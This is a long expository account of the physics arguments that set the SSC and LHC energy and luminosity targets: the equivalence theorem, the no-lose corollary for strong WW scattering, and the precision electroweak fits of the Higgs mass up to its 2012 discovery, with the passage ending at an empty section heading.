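The proof starts from the polarisation vector of a longitudinal W with momentum p and energy E:

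ε_L = p/M_W + a remainder of order M_W/E

The first term is the W's momentum divided by its mass. The symmetry of the electroweak theory fixes what happens when one puts a W's momentum in place of its polarisation: apart from a constant factor, the result is the amplitude for the field component w that the W absorbed when it became massive. At high energy the remainder is small, so

M(W_L, W_L, …) = M(w, w, …) + corrections of order M_W/E

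The decay of a heavy Higgs boson into two longitudinal W bosons gives a check. The amplitude is g m_H²/(2M_W) when computed with W bosons and 2λv when computed with the absorbed components, where λ = m_H²/(2v²) is the strength of their interaction. Since M_W = gv/2, both expressions equal m_H²/v.

The proof is harder with several longitudinal W bosons. The leading terms grow with energy and largely cancel one another, so a small remainder multiplied by a growing term may not be small. Lee and colleagues had an argument for a single longitudinal boson, and other theorists had shown the equivalence only for the first estimate in perturbation theory. Neither result covered several bosons interacting through a strong force, where the first estimate is unreliable. Chanowitz and Gaillard extended the proof to any number of longitudinal bosons and to all orders in the symmetry-breaking force.

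As Chanowitz stressed in his 1998 lecture, one consequence is that physicists had already found part of the symmetry-breaking sector without finding a Higgs boson. They can measure the forces inside that sector by colliding longitudinal W and Z bosons. A second consequence is that the W scattering amplitude must begin as s/v², which grows with energy, whatever the unknown force is, provided the sector contains no other light particles. The proof uses only the symmetries of the sector, as Weinberg's did for pions. The formula holds at energies well above the W mass and well below the mass of the new particles.

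### How large the collider had to be

At the time, American physicists were planning the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), a proton collider with a proposed collision energy of 40 TeV. Chanowitz and Gaillard compared that energy with three lower ones.

They used two models of strong scattering. One contains a 1 TeV Higgs boson. In the other, each partial wave follows the growing formula until it reaches its unitarity limit and then stays there. The second model is deliberately cautious because it leaves out any resonance like the rho meson, which would increase the number of W pairs. The table gives the number of W pairs with a combined mass above 1 TeV that they expected in a year. It counts only pairs in which each W boson decays into a charged lepton (an electron or a heavier relative) and a neutrino.

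| Collision energy | Ordinary pairs | Extra pairs, 1 TeV Higgs boson | Extra pairs, cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 TeV | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 TeV | 42 | 33 | 16 |
| 30 TeV | 76 | 82 | 44 |
| 40 TeV | 100 | 140 | 84 |

A count of 100 typically fluctuates by about 10, so either model would stand out clearly at 40 TeV, but neither would at 10 TeV. At 20 TeV the extra pairs might be visible if the estimates were exactly right, but Chanowitz and Gaillard judged the uncertainties too large and called that energy inadequate. They considered 30 TeV marginal because an error of a factor of three would hide the signal.

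The signal depends so steeply on energy because a quark carries only part of its proton's energy, and a W carries only part of the energy of the quark that emits it. W pairs above 1 TeV are therefore close to the most energetic that a smaller collider can produce.

A collider needs enough collisions as well as enough energy. The table assumes a luminosity, or collision rate per unit area, of 10³³ per square centimetre per second. Physicists measure the amount of data in inverse femtobarns (fb⁻¹). A process with a cross-section of one femtobarn, or 10⁻³⁹ cm², happens on average once per inverse femtobarn. A year at that luminosity gives about 10 fb⁻¹. With a tenth of that data, most of the signals would be only two or three times the size of a typical fluctuation, too small to support a discovery.

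In *Probing Electroweak Symmetry Breaking at the SSC*, Chanowitz (1987) turned these estimates into a "No-Lose Corollary". Either there are particles well below 1 TeV that the SSC can produce directly, or experimenters will see extra W and Z pairs, or both. He said he would not make this claim for a machine with half the energy or a tenth of the luminosity, and described the SSC as close to the smallest collider for which it held. The win condition now specified an energy and an amount of data that a laboratory could build a collider to reach.

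### What the absence of a signal would mean

The guarantee requires an experiment that can rule out strong scattering as well as detect it. If a sufficiently sensitive experiment shows no extra pairs, something must have stopped the amplitude from growing before scattering became strong, and the particles responsible must be lighter than about 1 TeV.

In most searches for new particles, experimenters who find nothing move to higher energies, and the search has no natural end. Chanowitz pointed out in 2004 that if experiments confirmed the absence of strong WW scattering, physicists would instead look harder below 1 TeV. A null result would justify this only if the search had been able to detect the scattering.

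The absence of strong scattering settles the energy range but is not itself a discovery. In 1985 Chanowitz and Gaillard identified a range of masses where this would matter. A Higgs boson between 85 GeV and about 160 GeV, twice the W mass, would be too heavy for LEP, then under construction, and too light to decay into the pairs of real W or Z bosons that make a heavier one conspicuous at a proton collider. They wrote that it would "almost surely have escaped detection". The Higgs boson found in 2012, at 125 GeV, is in this range. By then experimenters had learned how to detect such a particle at a proton collider, but in 1985 the guarantee for this case was only that they would find no strong scattering and know to continue the search at lower masses.

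Finding a light particle would not by itself rule out a strong force at the TeV scale, because some theories with such a force also contain light particles that resemble a Higgs boson. The corollary therefore allows for both a light particle and strong scattering. Chanowitz concluded that physicists should look for strong scattering even after finding a Higgs candidate.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

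An advisory panel to the US Department of Energy recommended a large proton collider in July 1983, almost two years before Chanowitz and Gaillard circulated their long paper, so the argument did not create the SSC. It did give the project a reason for its size. In their history of the project, Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb describe a 40 TeV machine meant to reveal the origin of symmetry breaking even if the relevant masses were as high as 2 TeV. Theorists also worked on the question as part of the planning. In their introduction to the proceedings of a Berkeley workshop on symmetry breaking, Appelquist, Gaillard and Hinchliffe hoped that it had drawn their colleagues into the SSC effort. One working group at the workshop studied strongly interacting W and Z bosons.

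Designing for 2 TeV was expensive. Riordan and colleagues write that choosing 40 TeV added billions of dollars to the cost. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after the United States had spent about $2 billion on it, according to Riordan.

In hindsight, a smaller machine would have been enough to find the Higgs boson. According to a retrospective in Physics World, the 4 to 5 TeV collider that Fermilab proposed in 1983 would have sufficed, especially with stronger magnets later on. Riordan and colleagues also consider the LHC much better matched to its main goal, though "somewhat fortuitously", since few physicists took a Higgs boson as light as 125 GeV seriously before the late 1980s.

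These judgements rely on the mass of the Higgs boson, which nobody knew in 1983. A 5 TeV collider would have cost less and could have found a light Higgs boson. If there were no light Higgs boson, though, the machine could not have shown whether W bosons interact strongly, because even 10 TeV was far too little in the 1985 estimates. The SSC needed its extra energy to answer that question. Whether the extra energy was worth billions of dollars depends on how likely one thought it was that there was no light Higgs boson, and the theorem gives no probability for that.

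### The LHC: less energy and more data

CERN planned to build the LHC in the existing LEP tunnel, whose size limited the design energy to 14 TeV. By the 1985 estimates, this was too low. But the LHC's design luminosity was 10³⁴ cm⁻² s⁻¹, ten times that of the SSC and enough for about 100 fb⁻¹ of data a year. Theorists also found better ways to separate strong scattering from the background.

The SSC studies left one problem unresolved, which was that the lightest new particle might be well above the unitarity limit and out of the LHC's direct reach. In 1993 Chanowitz and his colleague William Kilgore addressed this in *Complementarity of Resonant and Nonresonant Strong WW Scattering at the LHC*, which estimates the "no-lose" luminosity, the amount of data needed to see a signal in at least one type of boson pair, whatever the new particle's mass.

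They modelled the new particle on the rho meson. It can form when a W meets a Z, so it produces a peak in the number of WZ pairs. It cannot form from two W bosons of the same charge, because their total charge is two units and the new particle has at most one. The two W bosons can still exchange it, and the symmetry of the theory makes this exchange weaken their scattering.

The two signals therefore change in opposite directions as the particle's mass increases. A light resonance gives a prominent WZ peak and suppresses like-charge scattering. With a heavy one, the peak moves out of reach and the suppression fades. In 2004 Chanowitz gave these minimum amounts of data:

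| Mass of the resonance | Like-charge W pairs | WZ pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 TeV | 200 fb⁻¹ | 44 fb⁻¹ |
| 2.5 TeV | 150 fb⁻¹ | 320 fb⁻¹ |
| 4 TeV | 110 fb⁻¹ | no usable signal |

For each mass, only the easier search has to succeed. At 1.8 TeV this is the WZ search, which needs 44 fb⁻¹, and at the two higher masses it is the search for like-charge pairs. The hardest case is 2.5 TeV, where the WZ peak is already faint and like-charge scattering is still partly suppressed. Chanowitz therefore put the "no-lose" luminosity at 150 fb⁻¹, about a year and a half of running at the design rate. At 4 TeV, more data would not make the WZ search succeed, because no selection of events makes the signal as large as the background.

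A signal had to pass three tests to count. It had to be at least five times the typical fluctuation of the background, so that a chance excess of that size would be very unlikely. It had to be at least three times the typical fluctuation of signal and background together, so that experimenters who saw no excess could exclude strong scattering with reasonable confidence. It also had to be at least as large as the background, in case the background estimate was wrong.

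The figure of 150 fb⁻¹ also depends on how reliably the detector picks up charged leptons. The most troublesome background to like-charge W pairs comes from ordinary events with three charged leptons, when the one with the opposite charge goes undetected. In 1998 Chanowitz calculated that the 2.5 TeV case would need 105 fb⁻¹ if the detector picked up every such lepton within its range, 115 fb⁻¹ if it detected 98% of them, 148 fb⁻¹ at 95% and about 200 fb⁻¹ at 90%. At 95%, he expected only about 12 signal events and 6 background events in every 100 fb⁻¹.

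Chanowitz described these as theorists' estimates, simplified and optimistic, with no simulation of a real detector. He expected experimenters to do better once they had data to test their methods on, as they had at LEP, where they soon surpassed the early projections for Higgs searches. That was reasonable, but it does not follow from the unitarity argument. The energy limit follows from established laws, while the 150 fb⁻¹ figure also depends on models and some guesses about equipment.

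In *What if there is no Higgs boson?*, an article for the website of the LHC's ATLAS detector, Chanowitz (2011) calls the LHC a "no-lose" accelerator "at its design energy and intensity". The qualification mattered because the LHC had begun its main physics programme in 2010 at 7 TeV, half its design energy.

### Light Higgs bosons that the LHC might miss

If experimenters at the LHC excluded strong scattering and still found no Higgs boson, they would know that they had missed something below 1 TeV. One possibility Chanowitz suggested was a light Higgs boson that decays in unexpected ways, for instance into particles that leave no trace in the detector.

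Several Higgs bosons might also share the coupling to the W and Z that a single one would have. Each would then couple more weakly, and experimenters would produce fewer of each kind. This happens in some versions of supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that gives every known particle a partner. The simplest version has two neutral Higgs bosons that can couple to pairs of Z bosons, and a slightly extended one, the next-to-minimal model, has three. In 1996 John Gunion, Howard Haber and Takeo Moroi found combinations of this model's constants for which neither LEP nor the LHC, even with 600 fb⁻¹ of data, would detect any of its Higgs bosons.

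Theorists later tried to prove a no-lose theorem for the next-to-minimal model at the LHC. They scanned the model's constants again, assuming 300 fb⁻¹ of data and improved search methods, and added searches for light Higgs bosons made by the fusion of two W bosons. At least one Higgs boson was then detectable at every point they scanned. But they had left out all cases in which a Higgs boson can decay into other Higgs bosons or into supersymmetric partners. The theorem was therefore incomplete, because such decays could hide the particle.

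An electron–positron collider avoids this problem. Electrons and positrons have no parts, so experimenters know the total energy of each collision, which they do not know when one quark hits another. If the collision makes a Z and another particle, they can measure the Z from its decay into two electrons or two muons, then use conservation of energy and momentum to work out the other particle's mass without detecting it.

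Espinosa and Gunion (1998), in *A No-Lose Theorem for Higgs Searches at a Future Linear Collider*, used this method to cover hidden decays and shared couplings together. They considered a collider with an energy of 500 GeV. Let K_i be the share of the i-th Higgs boson in the total squared coupling to Z pairs, and m_i its mass. Their argument rests on two conditions:

Σ K_i = 1 and Σ K_i m_i² ≤ m_B²

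The first means that, however many Higgs bosons there are, their combined coupling is at least that of a single standard one. The second means that the bosons with large shares cannot all be heavy. The limit m_B comes from requiring that the forces among Higgs bosons stay weak enough for perturbation theory at energies up to about 10¹⁶ GeV. This limit is about 140 GeV in the next-to-minimal model and about 200 GeV in supersymmetric models generally.

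In the next-to-minimal model, the hardest case has three Higgs bosons at 140 GeV, each with a third of the coupling. At a collision energy of 300 GeV, the cross-section for making one of them with a Z is still about 61 femtobarns. With 10 fb⁻¹ of data, that gives roughly 600 events. Espinosa and Gunion considered this more than enough, so this machine would easily find a Higgs boson even in the model where, as of 1996, the LHC was not guaranteed to find one.

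Their worst case has so many Higgs bosons, with masses so close together, that the detector cannot separate the peaks. About ten bosons would be enough. If the bosons' shares are spread evenly over all masses from zero upwards, the second condition allows the spread to reach √3 times m_B, or about 340 GeV. Experimenters would then have to recognise a broad excess with no peak.

With 500 fb⁻¹ of data, a full-strength signal between 70 and 200 GeV would be about 1,350 events over a background of 6,350. Only 40 to 55% of the Higgs bosons' combined coupling might lie in that range, so the excess could be as small as 540 events, or 8.5% of the background. An excess that size would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but experimenters would have to know the background to within a few per cent. Above 100 GeV, where ordinary Z bosons add less to the background, the excess would be about 20% of it.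 Espinosa and Gunion concluded that the guarantee needs more than 100 fb⁻¹, and that measuring how the coupling is spread over different masses could well need 500 fb⁻¹ or more.

This theorem has a more speculative premise than the one about W scattering. No experiment has tested whether the Higgs forces remain weak up to 10¹⁶ GeV, about a trillion times the energy of the LHC, and the premise excludes strong scattering. Espinosa and Gunion had some independent support, because precision measurements of the Z and W also favoured an average mass below about 200 GeV. Their result is best read as a complement to the LHC argument. If the LHC showed that the symmetry-breaking sector was light and weak, the proposed linear collider, which nobody has built, could find it.

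### Models without a Higgs boson

In the models with an extra dimension of space, heavier relatives of the W, Z and photon take over the Higgs boson's role. Such a model could have no Higgs boson and no strong scattering at energies the LHC could reach.

Birkedal, Matchev and Perelstein (2005), in *Collider Phenomenology of the Higgsless Models*, showed why this would not leave the LHC with nothing to find. The new bosons can slow the growth only if their couplings satisfy certain equations, called sum rules. For the collision of a W with a Z, the first is

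g_WWZZ = g²_WWZ + Σ g_i²

The left side is the strength of the interaction in which two W and two Z bosons meet at a point, g_WWZ is the coupling of two W bosons to a Z, and g_i is the coupling of the i-th new boson to a W and a Z. This rule cancels the part of the amplitude that grows as the fourth power of the energy. A second rule, which also contains the masses, cancels the part that grows as the square. Any Higgsless model that works must satisfy both rules at least approximately.

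In one widely studied class of these models, the energy Λ at which unitarity finally fails is related to the mass M₁ of the lightest new boson:

Λ ≈ 3π⁴M_W²/(g²M₁)

If the first boson's mass M₁ is 500 GeV, interactions become strong at an energy Λ of about 9 TeV; if M₁ is 1 TeV, Λ falls to about 4.4 TeV. A heavier boson is harder to produce, but interactions then become strong at a lower energy, so a model cannot put both the boson and the strong interactions far beyond a collider's reach. Birkedal and colleagues concluded that the first boson should appear below about 1 TeV.

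It would also be easy to recognise. A 700 GeV boson of this kind would have a width of only about 15 GeV, almost twenty times narrower than a Higgs boson of the same mass. In 300 fb⁻¹ they expected 130 events in which it decays to a W and a Z that both decay to charged leptons, compared with 6 from the main background. They estimated that 10 fb⁻¹ would be enough to find the boson up to 550 GeV and 60 fb⁻¹ up to 1 TeV, before allowing for misidentified leptons. These luminosities are all within the "no-lose" luminosity for strong scattering.

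A study of particular models cannot exclude a mechanism that nobody has thought of, a possibility Chanowitz also considered. The amplitude s/v² describes W scattering below the scale of any new physics whose effects fade at low energy, even if mass does not come from Higgs-type symmetry breaking. In his 2011 article, he expected strong WW scattering in such a case. Experimenters would see the extra pairs but find it very hard to tell this mechanism from a strong force that breaks the symmetry in the usual way.

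## How precision measurements narrowed the expected Higgs mass, 1989 to 2011

The unitarity argument allowed a Higgs boson of any mass up to about 1 TeV, without favoring any part of that range. Precise measurements of the Z boson helped narrow it. From 1989, experimenters at LEP and at the SLC collider in Stanford produced Z bosons in large numbers and measured their properties precisely enough to be sensitive to the slight effects of particles too heavy for either machine to make. Physicists used these measurements to estimate the mass of the top quark before anyone had detected one, and then the mass of the Higgs boson.

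### How a heavy particle shifts a measured quantity

In quantum theory, a Z boson can briefly turn into a top quark and its antiparticle, which then turn back into a Z. The pair is much heavier than the Z, so it never reaches a detector, but it still contributes to the amplitudes for processes involving the Z. Similarly, a W boson can briefly turn into a top quark and a bottom antiquark, or emit a Higgs boson and reabsorb it. Physicists call these contributions loop corrections, after the closed loops in the diagrams that represent them.

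The W mass shows how large the corrections are. The electroweak theory gives this mass in terms of three accurately measured numbers: the Z mass, the Fermi constant and α, the strength of electromagnetism. Reina and Silvestrini (2025), in *Electroweak precision tests*, write the relation as

M_W² = (M_Z²/2) × [1 + √(1 − √8 πα(1 + Δr)/(G_F M_Z²))]

where Δr stands for all the loop corrections together. Setting Δr to zero gives a W mass of 80.94 GeV. The measured value is 80.36 GeV, with an error below 0.01 GeV, so the theory without loops misses by more than 70 times the error. To match the measurement, Δr must be about 0.038.

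Loops of low-mass particles make electromagnetism stronger at short distances, and this effect alone would lower the prediction to about 79.96 GeV. The top quark raises it by about half a GeV. Most of the remaining correction comes from loops containing W, Z and Higgs bosons.

Heavier particles normally affect low-energy measurements less. The top quark is an exception because it gets its mass from the Higgs field, so a heavier top quark interacts more strongly with that field. It is also about forty times as heavy as its partner, the bottom quark. The W boson's loop contains one of each, while the Z boson's loops contain two of the same kind, so the masses of the two bosons shift by different amounts. The difference grows as the square of the top quark's mass, whereas the Higgs boson's effect grows only as the logarithm of its own mass.

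The predicted W mass is much more sensitive to the top mass than to the Higgs mass. According to the error estimates in *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (Fischer, Haller and colleagues, 2026), an extra 1 GeV of top mass raises the predicted W mass by 5.8 MeV (an MeV is a thousandth of a GeV). Because the effect grows with the square of the top mass, a top quark of 200 GeV instead of 100 GeV would raise the prediction by about 500 MeV. Doubling the Higgs mass from 100 to 200 GeV lowers the prediction by only about 40 MeV, and doubling it again lowers it by roughly 50 MeV more. If everything else were known perfectly, measuring the W mass to 15 MeV would fix the top mass to within 3 GeV but leave a Higgs mass of around 100 GeV uncertain by nearly 30%.

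For this reason physicists fit the logarithm of the Higgs mass. In 2002 the combined data gave

log₁₀(m_H/GeV) = 1.97 ± 0.19

according to *Precision Tests of the Electroweak Interactions at LEP/SLC*. Since 10^1.97 is 93 and 10^0.19 is 1.55, the error multiplies or divides the mass by 1.55, for a range of about 60 to 145 GeV. The same error around a central value of 500 GeV would have given a range of 320 to 775 GeV. To get the 95% upper limit, one goes up by 1.64 times the error, which gives 192 GeV. The published limit was 193 GeV. The same review inferred a top mass of 178 GeV with an error of about 6%.

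### The top quark as a test of the method

In the early 1990s the Particle Data Group, which compiles particle physics measurements, published a top quark mass of 169 GeV (+16/−18 GeV), inferred from precision data. The fit assumed a Higgs mass of 300 GeV. Reina and Silvestrini report that varying the Higgs mass from 60 to 1,000 GeV moved the estimate up by as much as 17 GeV or down by as much as 20. The Tevatron experiments measured the top quark's mass as 180 ± 12 GeV in 1995. Later measurements gave about 172.5 GeV, closer to the estimate.

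This prediction was published before the discovery, and it was much more precise than the theorem that required a top quark or a substitute below 3 TeV. It also suggested that no unknown particle was shifting the same quantities by a comparable amount, unless several such shifts happened to cancel.

The successful prediction of the top quark mass only partly supports the Higgs estimate. Suppose that an unknown particle had raised the W mass by 40 MeV. A top mass inferred from the W mass would have been wrong by about 7 GeV, well within the quoted error, but an inferred Higgs mass would have been wrong by a factor of about two. The top quark result showed that the loop calculations work, but it could not show that the Standard Model is complete to the accuracy that a Higgs estimate needs.

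### The Higgs fits from 1998 to 2012

Once the top quark mass was known, the Higgs mass was the only important unknown left in the fit. The LEP Electroweak Working Group combined results from the LEP experiments, Stanford and the Tevatron, and regularly updated its estimate of the Higgs mass.

The 1998 figures below are from *Precision tests of the Standard Model from Z physics*, and the 2001 figures are from *Precision tests of the Electroweak interactions at e+e- collisions*. The 2005 limit is from the final report on the Z data, *Precision Electroweak Measurements on the Z Resonance*, which covers 17 million Z decays at LEP and 600,000 at SLC. *Precision Tests of Electroweak Interactions* (2008) gives the 2008 limit, and Reina and Silvestrini quote the working group's last result before the discovery.

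| Year | Best value | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 76 GeV (+85, −47) | 262 GeV |
| 2001 | 91 GeV (+49, −33) | 196 GeV |
| 2002 | 94 GeV (+52, −35) | 193 GeV |
| 2005 | none given | 285 GeV |
| 2008 | none given | 160 GeV |
| 2012 | 94 GeV (+29, −24) | 154 GeV |

The limit jumped in 2005 mainly because of the top quark. The top quark's effect is much larger than the Higgs boson's, so a small change in the measured top mass leads to a large change in the inferred Higgs mass. *The Top Priority*, a 2003 review, calculates that a top mass 5 GeV higher would raise the limit from 200 to 280 GeV. Soon afterwards, the Tevatron average rose from 174 to 178 GeV. By 2008 it had fallen to 172.6 GeV, with an error of 1.4 GeV, and the Higgs limit fell with it.

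More precise measurements of the W mass also helped narrow the expected Higgs mass. The error on the W mass was 33 MeV in 2002. *2012 Update of the Combination of CDF and D0 Results* gives an error of 15 MeV for the Tevatron and LEP measurements combined.

Reina and Silvestrini also show how little the precision data alone constrain the Higgs mass. They repeated the fit in 2025 without the direct measurements of the top mass, the Higgs mass and the other inputs, and got a Higgs mass of 247 ± 223 GeV. The narrow range before 2012 depended on the Tevatron's measurement of the top mass as much as on LEP's data.

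### What the direct searches excluded

Experimenters at LEP also looked for the Higgs boson itself, mainly in collisions that would produce it together with a Z. The collider's highest energy was about 209 GeV, and producing the Z uses 91 GeV of that, so the search could not reach much beyond 115 GeV. *Particle Physics and Cosmology* recounts that experimenters saw a hint of a particle at about 115 GeV in the last weeks before LEP closed in 2000, but could not confirm it. They set a lower limit of 114.4 GeV on the Higgs mass at 95% confidence.

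That limit means that a Higgs boson with exactly that mass would have had a 5% chance of escaping detection, as Chanowitz pointed out. A much lighter one would have had almost no chance. People easily misread the limit as a 5% chance that the Higgs boson is lighter.

Before the LHC produced results, the Tevatron experiments excluded a small range around 160 GeV, where a Higgs boson becomes heavy enough to decay into two real W bosons. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (Mättig and Stöltzner, 2018) puts the indirect upper limit at 157 GeV, slightly above Reina and Silvestrini's figure. Anyone who trusted the Standard Model therefore expected a Higgs boson between about 114 and 157 GeV. Almost all of that range fell within the one where Chanowitz and Gaillard had warned in 1985 that a Higgs boson might escape detection.

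### Chanowitz's objection

Chanowitz did not think the data justified this confidence. He argued this in 2001 in *The Z → b̄b decay asymmetry*, subtitled "lose-lose for the Standard Model", and extended the argument in *Electroweak Data and the Higgs Boson Mass* (2002).

Measurements of the weak mixing angle θ_W, expressed as sin² θ_W, constrain the Higgs mass most tightly. Loop corrections shift the value that experimenters infer from Z bosons, and a heavier Higgs boson makes that value larger. The two most precise measurements used different asymmetries. At SLC, physicists collided electrons of known spin direction with positrons and compared how often left-handed and right-handed electrons produced a Z. At LEP, they compared how often bottom quarks from Z decays went forward, in the direction of the electron beam, and how often they went backward.

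The SLC measurement gave 0.23098 ± 0.00026 and the LEP one 0.23218 ± 0.00031. The two values are about three standard deviations apart (a standard deviation is the usual measure of a result's error), and chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand. The less precise asymmetries showed the same split. The three measurements that used only electrons and their heavier relatives agreed with one another, as did the three that used quarks, but the two groups also differed by about three standard deviations.

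They also implied very different Higgs masses. The first group favoured 55 GeV, with a 95% upper limit of 143 GeV. The quark measurements favoured 410 GeV, with a 95% lower limit of 145 GeV. The official best value of 94 GeV came from combining the two sets of data, neither of which favoured that mass on its own.

Other measurements favoured very different Higgs masses. The mass of the W boson, which experimenters measure by quite different methods, on its own favoured a Higgs mass of 23 GeV. NuTeV, an experiment at Fermilab, scattered neutrinos off nuclei. Its result also differed from the Standard Model prediction by three standard deviations, and the fit could accommodate it only with a Higgs mass above 660 GeV.

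In the 2001 paper, Chanowitz added the quark asymmetries one at a time. He started with the W mass, two other Z measurements and the asymmetries without quarks, which gave a Higgs mass of 37 GeV under one standard estimate of the electromagnetic strength. Adding the two less precise quark asymmetries raised this to 43 and then 53 GeV. The bottom-quark asymmetry, added last, raised it to 110 GeV.

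Suppose, then, that the quark and neutrino results were real. The Standard Model was wrong, and nobody could use it to infer the Higgs mass. If instead they came from some unnoticed experimental error, physicists should drop them. The fit then became good, but it gave a Higgs mass that LEP had already excluded. The 2002 paper gives these results:

| Data in the fit | Best Higgs mass | Probability of a fit at least this poor | Confidence level for a mass above 114 GeV |
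|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 94 GeV | 0.010 | 0.30 |
| Without NuTeV | 81 GeV | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Without the quark asymmetries | 45 GeV | 0.066 | 0.047 |
| Without either | 43 GeV | 0.65 | 0.035 |

A sound prediction needs good values in both of the last two columns, and no row of the table has both. Leaving out the quark asymmetries improves the agreement among the remaining data but worsens their agreement with the search limit by almost the same factor.

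Chanowitz left open which explanation was right. Experimental error was plausible for the quark asymmetries because all three rely on similar models of how quarks turn into visible particles, and because experimenters can confuse bottom quarks with charm quarks. But the error would have had to be far larger than they estimated. New physics was also hard to reconcile with the data, because the total rate at which the Z produces bottom quarks agreed with the theory. A new effect would therefore have had to change one of the bottom quark's two couplings to the Z a lot and the other hardly at all.

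The Standard Model could survive if the disagreements were statistical fluctuations, but Chanowitz stressed that both groups of measurements would need to have fluctuated, because the conflict with the LEP limit would get worse if only the quark results were off. He considered it unlikely that both had fluctuated and concluded that the data disfavoured the Standard Model but did not exclude it.

### How new physics could hide a heavy Higgs boson

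The second part of the objection holds even if all the data are sound. Many kinds of new particles would affect these measurements mainly through loops in the W and Z. Physicists summarise these effects with two numbers, S and T, which are both zero in the Standard Model. T measures how differently the new particles shift the W and the Z at zero momentum. S mainly measures how their effect on the Z and the photon changes with momentum.

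When Chanowitz let S and T vary in the fit that left out both anomalies, the quality of the fit hardly depended on the Higgs mass. It remained acceptable up to 3 TeV, and no mass in the range was disfavoured by much more than one standard deviation. The Higgs mass affects the data almost entirely through two quantities, the mixing angle and the W mass, so adjusting the two parameters S and T can offset any shift it causes. A Higgs boson of 1 TeV, for example, fits if S is −0.22 and T is +0.34.

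Chanowitz repeated the exercise in 2004 with newer data and found no significant preference for any mass between 10 and 3,000 GeV. The ordinary Standard Model fit at the time gave an upper limit of 240 GeV, and a Higgs that light would have left no strong WW scattering for the LHC to find. Chanowitz wrote that LEP could not definitively determine the scale of electroweak symmetry breaking, but that the LHC could.

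Theorists could easily invent particles that make T positive, but a negative S was much harder to get, although some models produced one. A heavy Higgs boson therefore needed a rather particular kind of new physics, with effects of about the right size to make the data look like those expected from a light one. One can reasonably find that implausible, but the precision data alone could not exclude it.

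### The reply, and what later data did to the objection

*The Top Priority* takes the objection seriously but shows how much it depended on the top quark mass. Without the quark asymmetries, its fit gives a Higgs mass of 42 GeV and a 95% upper limit of 120 GeV, which leaves a small range of allowed masses above the LEP limit. A heavier top quark would widen that range, so the review recommends waiting for a better measurement of the top mass before drawing conclusions. Chanowitz had himself noted that a higher top mass or a lower W mass would ease the conflict.

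*TASI Lectures on Precision Electroweak Physics* describes his argument as a "no-lose" case for new physics. That label is too strong, because a statistical fluctuation was a third possibility, and later measurements favour it.

The first evidence comes from the mixing angle, which experimenters at the Tevatron and the LHC have since measured in proton collisions, by methods that do not share the problems of the LEP quark measurements. Fischer and colleagues average their results to 0.23149 ± 0.00021, almost halfway between the two values that disagreed. If one of the old measurements had been right and the other badly wrong, the new average should have landed near the right one. Instead, each seems to have been off by about two standard deviations in opposite directions, which is the double fluctuation that Chanowitz thought unlikely. No later collider has repeated the old measurements,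 so their disagreement remains on record. In the 2026 fit, the bottom-quark asymmetry is still 2.3 standard deviations from the fitted value, and the SLC result is 2.0 away on the other side.

The measured W mass has also fallen, from 80.451 ± 0.033 GeV in 2002 to 80.3625 ± 0.0077 GeV in the average that Fischer and colleagues use, a drop of more than two and a half times the 2002 uncertainty. Using only the W mass measured by ATLAS, they infer a Higgs mass of 104 GeV. Using only the one measured by CMS, the LHC's other large general-purpose detector, they infer 116 GeV. The W mass no longer implies a Higgs boson so light that LEP should have found it.

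### The disputed W mass and the comparison with 125 GeV

That average leaves out the W mass published in 2022 by the CDF experiment at the Tevatron, which had an error of only 9 MeV, about half that of the previous world average. The measured mass was much higher than the Standard Model predicts and higher than earlier results, including those of DØ at the same collider. The disagreement prompted *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements* (2023), which compares the results on a common basis because the experiments had used different models of how quarks share a proton's momentum.

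CMS published a measurement in 2024 that is about as precise as CDF's and agrees with the others. Fischer and colleagues adjusted CDF's value to the same proton model as the other measurements in their comparison and got 80.432 ± 0.016 GeV, almost four standard deviations from the rest. The other measurements in their comparison agree very well, but when CDF's is included, the probability of so much disagreement by chance is about 6 in 10,000.

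Fischer and colleagues therefore exclude the CDF result, as do Reina and Silvestrini. They are judging which experiment to believe, since nobody has identified a mistake that explains CDF's number. The choice matters a good deal for the Higgs fit because CDF's value is close to the 2002 value of the W mass, which on its own favoured a Higgs boson of 23 GeV. If CDF were right, the known Higgs mass would no longer fit the precision data, and physicists would have evidence of new particles in the loops.

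In 2012 experimenters found the Higgs boson at 125 GeV, about one standard deviation above the working group's last estimate of 94 GeV and below its upper limit. The LEP experiments' final report, *Electroweak Measurements in Electron-Positron Collisions at W-Boson-Pair Energies at LEP* (2013), calls the precision data well compatible with that mass. The agreement then became slightly worse before it improved. *Combination of CDF and D0 W-Boson Mass Measurements* (2013) gives a difference of 1.3 standard deviations, and an earlier fit by Gfitter, the group that includes Fischer and colleagues, gives 1.7. Their 2026 fit, which leaves out the direct measurement of the Higgs mass, gives 112 +19/−17 GeV, 0.7 standard deviations from the measured value. Reina and Silvestrini, with slightly different inputs, get 106 ± 16 GeV.

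Now that the Higgs mass is known, physicists can use it to estimate S and T. If these are the only new effects, Fischer and colleagues find S = 0.01 ± 0.07 and T = 0.02 ± 0.05. Both are consistent with zero, so the cancellation that could have hidden a heavy Higgs boson did not occur. Nobody could have established this from the precision data before 2012, because every fit that gave a narrow mass range had assumed that S and T were zero.

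### What each argument assumed

The precision fits estimated the mass of the Higgs boson on the assumption that the Standard Model is complete, with one Higgs boson and no other unknown particles. From this estimate, experimenters at the LHC knew where to look first and had some idea of how likely a light Higgs boson was. But the LHC was there partly to test that assumption.

The unitarity argument did not depend on that condition. If experimenters at the LHC had excluded a Standard Model Higgs boson at every mass up to 1 TeV, the precision fits would have failed. Theorists would then have had to explain the LEP data with new particles and nonzero values of S and T, but the no-lose theorem would still have applied.

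## The discovery of 2012 and what has been tested since

In August 2011, when the LHC had been running at 7 TeV for more than a year, Mättig, Stöltzner and their colleagues emailed a questionnaire to about 15,000 particle physicists. They asked, among other things, how likely the LHC was to find the Standard Model Higgs boson. The answers ranged almost evenly from 0 to 100%, even though the precision fits pointed to a light Higgs boson within the collider's reach. About 35% of respondents put the probability at 40% or less, while 41% of theorists and 36% of experimentalists put it at 60% or more. Only 22% of theorists and 15% of experimentalists put it above 80%.

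### Disagreement about the outcome, agreement about the test

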